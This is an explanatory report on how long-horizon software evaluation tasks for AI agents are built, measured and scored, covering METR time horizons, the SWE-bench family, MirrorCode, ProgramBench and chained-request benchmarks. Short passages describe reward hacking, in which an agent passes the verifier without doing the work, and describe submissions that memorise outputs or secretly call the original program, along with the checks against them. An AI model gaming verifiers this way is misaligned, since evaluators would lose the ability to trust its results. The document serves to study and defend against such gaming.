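# Building long-horizon software evaluation tasks with AI help

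## What is a long-horizon software task, and how is its length measured?

A long-horizon software task is a piece of software work that would take a skilled person several hours or more and does not split into short, independent pieces. Examples include rewriting the slow core of a program without changing its results and tracing a fault through several connected services. Researchers give such tasks to AI agents and count how often the agents succeed. An agent is a language model that works over many steps using tools such as a command line. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them.

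Evaluators turned to long tasks because models kept mastering short ones. David Rein, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, described the usual pattern in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do poorly on a new benchmark, developers improve them, and scores rise until only errors in the benchmark keep them from 100%. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models. Longer tasks delay saturation, and the people who build them now give part of that work to AI.

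### The parts of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task called cuda_backtesting that takes a person about eight hours. The task is to speed up a Python backtesting tool, which replays past trades to see how a strategy would have performed, by writing custom CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics chips. The target is a thirtyfold speedup with all the tool's existing functions preserved.

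The *instructions* state that goal and its limits. The *environment* is the isolated computer set-up where the work happens, including its files, libraries, tools, services and network rules. For this task it needs the Python tool, some trading data, a CUDA compiler and a graphics chip. Builders often ship an environment as a *container*, a packaged copy that starts in the same state for every attempt.

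A *verifier* determines whether a submitted solution counts as correct. It can consist of tests, other programs, model judges or people. For this task it has to check both speed and output, because a verifier that only timed the program would accept a fast tool that got the trades wrong. A *reference solution* is a known correct solution, here a working set of kernels that reaches the target. Builders run it through the verifier to show that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts correct work. The time estimate, here eight hours, comes from either an expert's judgement or a *human baseline*, which is the measured time and success of skilled people attempting the same task.

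An agent also includes a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. The model proposes a command, the scaffold executes it inside the environment and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. The choice of scaffold can change scores, so a success rate describes the model and scaffold together. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks under two evaluation platforms, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the older platform. METR took this as evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

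### Why a thousand short problems do not make a long task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its measurements, counts solving a thousand separate mathematics problems, each of which would take a person an hour, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people or a thousand copies of a model could finish the problems in an hour without communicating. The same applies to finding a few stray sentences in ten million words of text. METR contrasts these tasks with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

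*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the amount of work in a task from its dependency depth, since "long" can describe either. Work is measured by the number of stages that a verifier can check separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages on the longest chain in which each stage builds on the one before. A hundred independent renames involve plenty of work but almost no depth. Changing a database's layout, then the storage code, then the programming interface, then the client program takes only four stages, but each depends on the one before, so a poor choice in the first spoils the rest.

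Adding repairs to a task lowers the chance that an agent completes all of them, even if no single repair is harder. An agent that makes each of four independent repairs with probability 80% will complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the same agent completed all four only 10% of the time, compounding alone could not explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark that arranges 304 bugs from 54 projects into 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct copy. Testing the bugs separately would have missed much of the difficulty.

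### Measures of length

People most often measure length in human time, but they also use tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), lines of code changed, and the agent's running time. These measures often rise together, but a task can be long by one and short by another.

Lines of code are a poor measure of effort. As Peng and colleagues point out, one shell command can modify hundreds of files. A bug that takes all day to find, meanwhile, may need only a one-line fix. Token counts are also unreliable, because an agent that retries failed commands or follows irrelevant paths produces a long record of a short task. Running time has the same weakness. It also depends on whose computers run the model, which is why METR does not report it. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look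 fewer things up.

Token counts and running time thus depend on the agent as much as the task, and both change when a new model arrives, while human time stays the same. Much of the appeal of human time is that readers can understand it without having seen the task.

A task's measured length depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave people a small set of real issues from METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. METR bases its estimates on newcomers' time, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project would often need less.

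Human time also doesn't measure how rare the necessary skill is. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so at least as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein accepted the point and said that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer science questions that few people can, but still struggle with errands. Rein suggested that task length may be closer to a measure of how many actions a job requires, but called this very much an open area.

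### The time horizon, step by step

An agent's *time horizon* summarizes its passes and failures as a single length of time. It is the human task length at which a curve fitted to those results predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. In one, the solver must repair a neural network with scrambled internal word representations. The other 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), take between one and 30 seconds. In one of these, the solver picks out the shell script from four file names. Kwa and colleagues could use these short tasks to measure GPT-2, a 2019 model that could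 do almost nothing longer.

The first step in measuring a task's length is to time people doing it. METR contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For example, if two people succeed in two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. These human baselines are expensive and scarce for long tasks, so the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the HCAST tasks instead.

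The resulting lengths are rough. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The lengths also leave out failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons were 28–47% higher, but the estimated pace of progress over the years hardly changed.

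Next, the evaluators run the agent several times on every task, because it can pass once and fail the next time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. The evaluators record the verifier's result as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, the researchers set the passing threshold at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

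Some passes should not count as successes. Reward hacking is passing the verifier without doing the intended work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to check its runs for reward hacking. Contamination is a model's prior exposure to a task, its solution or close copies, which inflates the model's score. METR keeps most of its tasks private to limit contamination.

The third step is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time:

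$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls each time t doubles. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the agent's observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so the fitted h is the agent's 50% horizon.

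Take an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6, facing a 16-hour task. The base-2 logarithms of 4 and 16 are 2 and 4, so the bracket comes to −2 and the exponent to 1.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32, P is 1/4.32, or 23%. The same curve gives the other values here:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
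| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, this agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes on the original tasks. By March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on an enlarged set of tasks.

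### What the number does not mean

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to four hours of human work, which the agent may finish in far less time. It does not mean that the agent can run unattended for four hours.

An agent with a four-hour time horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular four-hour task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% success rate comes from averaging tasks the agent reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails, so an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again.

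The time horizon also can't be converted into a share of a job. METR's tasks are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated background and results that no program can score. Kwa noted that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The agent in the table would fail nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily halve the remaining human effort, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take longer to resolve.

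The figure does not carry over to other kinds of work. Kwa says horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models' vision was poor. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark. These horizons depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks, and they don't show how a model solves a problem or why it fails.

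Even within software, estimates of a model's time horizon have wide error bars. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa reported having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With intervals this wide, it makes little sense to rank two models on a 10% difference in horizon.

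### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

For a given slope, the logistic formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. An agent with a four-minute horizon therefore has the same predicted chance of success on a 16-minute task as an agent with a four-hour horizon has on a 16-hour task. This builds in the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI.

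In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of time in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was the same for all the models and could never fall as time increased. They also drew on item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Under this approach, a task is difficult if AI systems fail it, however long it takes people.

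Their curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a longer task in that range is barely harder for an AI than a shorter one. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all twelve measures tried, the new models predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard fit did. This evidence comes from pooling results across AI systems, and for most individual systems the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance.

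The correction mainly affects systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. It barely changes the multi-hour estimates, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they found that their own ability scores, once rescaled, track METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore work better as a general ability scale than as a literal record of task lengths.

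The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond that, and the curve could flatten again or steepen. Builders who stretch a task from three days to three weeks therefore cannot assume it has become proportionally harder for an AI.

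## Where do tasks that take hours or weeks come from?

A three-week task needs three weeks of connected work and a reliable way to tell whether the result is right. Benchmark builders get both in four ways. They take changes that developers have already made to real code, recruit experts to invent new work, have the agent rebuild an existing program without its source code, or give the agent a series of requests, each starting from the code it wrote for the previous one. Each method leaves out some kinds of software work.

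### Mining changes that developers have already made

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and set the pattern for this method. It draws on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users describe a bug or a missing feature in a post called an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. To make a task, the builders restore the project to its state just before the change and give the agent the issue. They withhold the developer's fix and the tests, using the fix as the reference solution and the tests as the verifier.

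John Yang, one of SWE-bench's creators, explained why the benchmark uses existing tests in *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. People wrote the tests for HumanEval, an earlier set of short programming problems, but Yang's group couldn't afford that. Yang said that finding 2,294 tasks was easy, but making them run the same way on other people's machines took another three or four months.

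A mined task is only as long as the change behind it, which in SWE-bench could be a tweak to one helper function. The tests can also be unfair to other solvers, because the original developer wrote them around one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function by a name that isn't in the issue, so a solver who adds the feature but names the function differently fails.

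By June 2026, SWE-bench could measure little further improvement in AI models. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the subset of tasks that human reviewers judged clear and fair.

SWE-bench Pro applies the recipe to bigger changes. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, count 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), some of them private and commercial. According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the instructions are complete and include the interface that the tests require. That prevents failures like the pyreverse one, but it also gives the agent part of the design. The changes are still not very large, averaging 120 lines of code according to Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark. Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% by June 2026 with Anthropic's scaffold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

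Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) was an attempt to get longer and less scripted tasks from the same material. Its builders took 100 tasks from 12 production repositories. If a developer had built a feature over five pull requests, for example, the builders merged all five into one task. They chose changes by project maintainers or people with hundreds of earlier contributions, which gave them some confidence in the reference solutions.

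The instructions read like messages between colleagues, such as a bug report in a chat channel or a product manager's description of how a feature should behave. One task is based on a change to Harbor, a framework for running AI evaluations, in which a developer added support for tasks with several steps. The developer's code identifies such a task by a folder named "steps". The name "phases" would have worked just as well, and the instruction lets the agent choose. An ordinary test can't allow for that choice, because its writer has to know the folder's name in advance.

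Snorkel AI therefore has a second agent, the validation agent, write some of the tests after the solution is submitted. An expert supplies general recipes for these tests, such as checking that several steps run in order and that their results combine properly. The validation agent reads the submitted code to find the names the solver used, then turns each recipe into a script that works with that code. A language model reviews the scripts and can send them back for revision. The final scripts run with no model involved. Conventional tests still cover anything with a fixed interface, such as the requirement that Harbor's existing one-step tasks keep working.

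Because the instructions left so much unsaid, the builders also had to decide what a recipe may fairly demand. Henry Ehrenberg, who led the research, gave three grounds for a fair demand. The instruction may ask for the behaviour outright. The codebase may have a consistent practice that affects how things work, such as a single authentication system that every part uses. Or there may be no defensible alternative. For example, an interface that could return 20 million items has to limit or split its response, even if the instruction doesn't mention it.

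Code that behaves correctly can still fail. Another language model, the taste judge, compares it with the conventions of the surrounding project and rejects work that would earn a D or lower. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had a similar worry when it built its benchmark FrontierCode. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* explains that existing benchmarks kept rewarding code that passed its tests but would not survive in a real codebase.

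In mid-July 2026 the best model on Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5, met the full standard on 29.1% of tasks. On 30 July, Snorkel AI (2026) published a refreshed leaderboard on which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, more than four points above Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 30.5%. Each solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. Models with identical scores can evidently have quite different strengths. To check that the unsolved tasks could be solved, the builders wrote versions with much more guidance, and agents solved all but about five of them.

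Even with grouping, mining can only supply work that someone has already finished and recorded. It suits improvements to existing projects better than programs built from nothing. For public projects, the fix is also on the internet from the start, so Snorkel AI used only changes from February 2026 or later and keeps half of its tasks private.

### Commissioning new tasks from experts

DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, uses real repositories but doesn't take its tasks from their history. People think up a feature that a project lacks and write tests for it, so no merged pull request contains the answer. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an example from the programming language ABS, where a program can already select a range of items from a list. The agent has to add a step setting so that a program can also take every second or every tenth item.

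There are 113 of these tasks, and Zeng and colleagues say each verifier also checks that the project's existing behaviour still works. The reference solutions average 668 lines, five to six times the average Datacurve gives for SWE-bench Pro. Even so, GPT-5.5 was already solving 70% of the tasks around June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%, so the benchmark still showed clear differences between models.

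The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are much longer. Eleven contributors wrote 20 tasks, each estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The tasks are long because their goals are large. One task is to port Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers, from the language Go to Rust. Others are to write a C compiler, to build a spreadsheet like Excel, and to build a chat service that runs on several servers and recovers when one crashes. The instructions describe the outcome and leave the method open.

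Logged attempts average 27.2 million tokens, and the longest reached 877 million. These counts include text that the model rereads at later steps, so they overstate how much the agent wrote. The median number of steps is 2,347 on SWE-Marathon, compared with 583 on SWE-bench Pro and 187 on SWE-bench.

These tasks have no past fix to supply the tests, so their verifiers often check the agent's work against an existing program. In one task, the agent builds a tool that helps code editors understand Java, and the verifier makes 68,186 comparisons with an established tool of that kind. For the C compiler, the verifier compares results with the standard compiler gcc on 896 tests. A few tasks have a numerical target instead. In one, the agent must arrange the instructions of a small program so that it produces the right output in under 1,250 cycles on an invented processor.

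Tests like these can pass even when a chat service is unpleasant or impossible to use. For four of the five product clones, a second agent therefore operates the finished product through its screen and scores the interface. The final score is the lower of the test and interface scores, so a submission with a broken interface gets a low score even if all its underlying functions work.

Desai and colleagues could not judge a task's difficulty from its specification, so they ran a few leading agents on each candidate task, usually three times. Reviewers then read the logs to see whether a failure came from the agent or from a fault in the task, such as an ambiguous instruction or a missing library. They also confirmed that the reference solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed.

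All this work yields only 20 tasks, so a single faulty verifier can shift an agent's score by as much as five percentage points. The builders also selected for strong verifiers, which excludes long jobs whose results are hard to check. The task lengths are estimates that the authors submitted with their tasks, which are weaker evidence than the timed attempts behind many of METR's shorter tasks. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, and each succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts.

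### Rebuilding a program without its source

If the task is to reproduce an existing program, anyone can settle most questions about what is correct by running that program. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with METR to develop a benchmark on this principle, described in *MirrorCode*. The benchmark has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. One of them, gotree, is a toolkit for biologists that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go.

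The agent starts with documentation for gotree and a black-box copy of the program, which it can run but not read. It can try any command on any input and look at the output, but it has no access to the source code or the internet.

Third, the agent gets a set of visible tests that show which parts of the program the verifier will cover. Epoch AI also provides a tool that the agent can use to score its work on these tests any number of times without ending the session. The agent has to plan a whole program because there is no original code to translate piece by piece. For the public leaderboard, it generally does the task twice, once in Go and once in Ada, a much rarer language.

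When the agent submits, the scoring system copies its code into a separate container that doesn't hold the original program, so a submission that secretly called gotree would fail. The verifier runs the visible tests and a hidden set, which makes up 34% of all tests on average. Without hidden tests, an agent could pass by storing the right output for every known input instead of writing the program.

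On each test, the new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. A target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and one mismatch leaves the task unsolved. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a rarely used command for dates. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, though it doesn't meet the strict standard. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on its version. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, a wide range that reflects how little is known about how long people take on tasks of this length.

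*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle at a larger scale. Its 200 targets range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 does much of the construction by compiling each program, writing the tests and removing source code from the documentation. The pipeline needs only a repository that produces a working program, so adding targets is fairly easy.

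Solvers get less help than in MirrorCode. They have documentation and a black-box copy of the program, but they see none of the tests, of which there are a median of 770 per target. They can write in any programming language. Each run is limited to six hours and 1,000 steps, whereas MirrorCode's leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens. These limits don't seem to have mattered much, since agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs.

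In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to complete a task when it rebuilt cmatrix, a program that shows an animation in the terminal.

### Could anyone discover what ProgramBench tests?

The solvers' complete failure at launch made some readers doubt the benchmark. In ProgramBench, the agent that writes the tests can read the source code, and it keeps adding tests to run lines of code that the existing tests miss. The solver sees the program only from the outside, so a test may cover a feature that the solver has no reason to think exists.

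*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical backdoored program that behaves normally until someone types one secret string. A solver could in principle try that string, but finding it would have nothing to do with programming skill. The post also gives a real example from Seqtk, a tool for handling biological sequences and one of the 200 targets. According to the post, the tests cover two Seqtk subcommands, one of them called kfreq, that the solver's documentation doesn't mention, and the agent that wrote the tests knew this.

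Yang and colleagues anticipated the objection. Their paper reports an audit of all 200 tasks, which found no test that uses an undocumented option or subcommand. They also argue that the solver can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command on the original program.

That argument works for details such as how a number is rounded, where the solver already knows which command to run, but not when nothing shows the solver that a command exists. On seqtk, the audit and the post contradict each other unless they mean different things by "documentation". Checking whether seqtk's built-in help lists the two subcommands when run in the solver's container would largely settle this.

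In the Snorkel AI interview, Yang returned to the general complaint but didn't discuss seqtk. Yang said that people had called SWE-bench impossible too, and that such scepticism is helpful. Yang added that ProgramBench measures curiosity as well as coding, since a solver that hasn't probed the program enough will fail however well it writes software. This is a reasonable defence of making discovery part of the task, but it applies only where probing could have revealed the answer. It doesn't cover "kfreq", which nobody would guess by being curious.

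A solver must pass every test, so one unfair test in 770, checking behaviour the solver can't discover, makes a task unsolvable in practice. A looser measure counts the programs on which a model passes at least 95% of tests. A perfect solver would still reach that threshold if fewer than one test in twenty were unfair, but the best model reached it on only 3% of programs. Unfair tests could partly explain why the score on the strict measure is zero, but they would have to be very common to explain the low scores overall.

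A commenter on the post also questions the tests, because the original program fails 79 of them for one target, about a tenth of that suite. The suite marks these as ignored, following the paper's rule of discarding any test that the original does not reliably pass, so they don't lower a solver's score. They do suggest that the test-writing agent makes frequent mistakes. Another commenter asks how well people would do. Without a human baseline, it's hard to interpret a model's score of zero.

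One remedy in the post is to show solvers some of the tests, or at least tell them which ones failed. MirrorCode does both for its visible tests, which makes its design the fairer one. An agent that sees a test for an obscure command knows the command exists, and Epoch AI keeps enough tests hidden to catch a solution that only memorizes outputs.

Both benchmarks mostly cover programs that take text or files and produce repeatable output. A graphical application or a service that many people use at once would need another kind of verifier. ProgramBench does not score speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program can be hundreds of times slower than the original and still pass. The requirements never change during the work, and the model never has to ask a customer to clarify them. Most of the targets are open source, so a model may have seen the original code in training, a risk that Epoch AI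 screens for.

### Chaining requests on the agent's own code

A fourth way to make a task long is to have the agent build on its own earlier work. ChainSWE does this with single bugs. Multi-step SWE, by Zeng and colleagues, does it with much larger requests. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, for a total of 574 steps.

In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter, a program that runs code written in the Lua language. The first step is to support Lua 5.1, and in later steps the agent updates the same code to support newer versions, up to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some arithmetic. An agent that built its interpreter around a single number type then has to rework it without breaking features that Lua 5.3 didn't change.

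Zeng and colleagues base each step on material that existed before the benchmark, and use it for both the instruction and the verifier. For Lua, that material is each version's specification and official test suite. Other tasks follow a real project's release notes, or upgrade an old web application through newer versions of its framework and compare it with recordings of the original's behavior. Each step in a long chain then has a clear right answer. This approach also guards against the mismatch in the pyreverse case, where the tests required something that wasn't in the instruction.

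Eighteen of the tasks are about speed. The agent receives a real library without its optimized code and has to make one group of functions faster at each step. The score for step k is

$$r_k = c \cdot v$$

Here c is 1 if the library's output is still correct, including for functions from earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. v is 1 if the library's average speedup beats the reference solution's, and 0 otherwise. A fast library with wrong output scores zero, as does a correct one whose speedup falls just short of the reference.

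Agents have a limit of two to four hours for each step, which adds up to between 10 and 60 hours per task. These limits don't measure how long the work would take a person. When agents built a program from scratch, they spent a median of only 45 minutes on each step after the first.

An attempt succeeds only if the agent passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of nine models in November 2026, passed 56.8% of its steps but passed every step in only 18.5% of attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

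The 18.5% figure is much higher than it would be if the steps were independent. With a 56.8% chance of passing each step, an agent would then complete a typical eight-step chain about 1% of the time (0.568⁸). Failures tended to cluster instead. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

Early mistakes probably harm later work somewhat, but some tasks are also harder than others from beginning to end, which would produce the same pattern. To separate the two effects, Zeng and colleagues would have to start agents on each step from a correct copy of the earlier work, as the ChainSWE comparison did. They leave that for future work.

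*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has smaller steps and focuses more on the state of the code. It contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts from an empty folder and extends its own program as the specification grows. The specification covers what the program must do but not its internal structure, so a design that was convenient at the first checkpoint can make the fifth harder. Under the strict score, an agent must also pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

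None of the 15 agents in the paper completed any of the problems, and the best passed 14.8% of checkpoints. A later leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%. Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects and found it 2.3 times as wordy and, on their measure of structural decay, twice as eroded. Agents could pass a checkpoint with code that made the next one harder.

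ViBench takes its requests from anonymized records of customers' work on Replit, a platform where people build applications with an AI agent (*Partial Routing*, 2026). ViBench 2.0 has 241 requests for 17 products, or about 14 each. To verify a finished application, an agent opens it in a browser and follows a test plan written in ordinary language. This can cover buttons, forms and page layouts, which a comparison of printed output would miss, but it requires a model to interpret what is on the screen.

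In a fixed chain, the builders decide every request before the agent starts, so a poor first version never prompts a customer to change their mind. *SWE-INTERACT* tries to restore some of this back-and-forth with the customer. It takes 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and a third benchmark and gives each one a simulated user, who introduces the work over the course of a conversation.

### The benchmarks compared

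Most of the scores below are shares of tasks or attempts, but the SlopCodeBench figure is a share of checkpoints and the MirrorCode figure covers a single program. The task lengths aren't measured consistently either, because few builders have timed people on work this long.

| Benchmark | Source of the work | Tasks | Length | Verifier | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Past fixes on GitHub | 2,294 | One issue, sometimes a very small change | The developer's own tests | 95.0% on the Verified subset (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
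| SWE-bench Pro | Larger past changes | 1,865 | About 120 lines | Tests with a stated interface | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Grouped pull requests | 100 | Often several pull requests | Expert tests, validation agent, taste judge | Above 34.5% (three models tied, July 2026) |
| DeepSWE | New features by human authors | 113 | About 668 lines | Human-written tests | 70% (GPT-5.5, about June 2026) |
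| SWE-Marathon | New projects by human authors | 20 | 40–400 expert hours, estimated | Tests, comparisons, speed targets, screen-using agent | Under 30% (June 2026) |
| MirrorCode | Existing programs | 25 | 2–17 weeks for gotree, estimated | Exact output, visible and hidden tests | 2,000 of 2,001 tests on gotree (2026) |
| ProgramBench | Existing programs | 200 | Up to 6 hours of agent time | Hidden tests by an AI agent | 1 of 200 tasks (GPT-5.5, May 2026) |
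| Multi-step SWE | Chains of releases, upgrades and speedups | 69 | 10–60 hours of agent time at most | Official test suites, recordings, speed targets | 18.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
| SlopCodeBench | Growing specifications | 36 | 196 checkpoints in all | Tests, including those from earlier checkpoints | 16.3% of checkpoints (GPT-6 Astra, late 2026) |

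## How is a reproducible development environment built, and can AI build it?

Every task needs its code running in a repeatable environment, and setting this up took SWE-bench's creators months. A builder could leave the job to the agent under test, but a low score could then mean either that the agent wrote bad fixes or that it never got the program to start. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an environment-building tool from Microsoft, cites GitTaskBench, a benchmark that leaves set-up to the agents. In 65% of cases, the agents failed to build a working environment, so they never reached the problem. Most builders therefore prepare environments in advance, and many now have AI do it.

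### From repository to frozen container

In a hypothetical example, a Python library has a bug in how it reads dates, and a developer fixes it in a pull request that also adds two tests. The builder downloads the repository and selects the commit, or saved version of the code, from just before the fix. The builder should also remove the later history, where an agent could find the fix.

The next step is to work out which versions of Python and third-party libraries the code needs. The project's README, its dependency list and the scripts that test each new change usually provide most of this information. But a line in the dependency list such as "requests>=2.0" allows any later release, including those published after the developers wrote the code.

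The builder then writes the steps into a Dockerfile, a recipe from which the program Docker produces a container image:

```
FROM python:3.11-bookworm
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git build-essential
WORKDIR /workspace
COPY date-library/ .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
RUN pip install -e . pytest==8.3.4
```

The first line starts from a ready-made Linux image with Python 3.11. The second adds Git and a compiler. The next two copy in the code at the chosen commit, and the last two install the listed libraries, the project, and the test tool pytest.

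The builder now adds the two new tests and runs the whole suite, then applies the developer's fix and runs it again. In the example the results might look like this:

| Tests | Before the fix | After the fix | Role in the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 new tests | Fail | Pass | Must change from fail to pass |
| 397 existing tests | Pass | Pass | Must stay passing |
| 3 existing tests | Fail | Fail | None |

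If no test changes from fail to pass, the builder drops the task because there is no evidence that the tests detect the fix. The three tests that fail both times are not a problem. *EnvPilot* (2026) instructs its model judge to accept a test that runs and gets a wrong answer, but to treat the environment as broken if a test cannot run because a library is missing.

In compiled languages such as C++, the builder also has to recompile between the two runs, or the second run will test the old program. Once the results are confirmed, the builder saves the image. Evaluators distribute the image as well as the recipe, because the same recipe could install different libraries a year later.

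Set-up often goes wrong well before anyone notices. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a project with Java services, Python tools and a web front end. The front end needs Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The agent's seventh command installed Node 17 without an error. But Node 17 comes with version 3 of the encryption library OpenSSL, which no longer supports an old hashing method that the front end's build tool relies on. The problem only appeared at the fourteenth command, when the agent tested the front end. Undoing the last command or two would have left Node 17 in place.

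### How agents do the work

An agent sets up a repository much as a person would. It reads the build instructions, tries a command, reads the error, changes something and tries again. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) measured how much this loop helps on 103 tasks, each from a different repository, for which people had already written set-up instructions. An attempt succeeded only if the AI's environment produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the human-built one.

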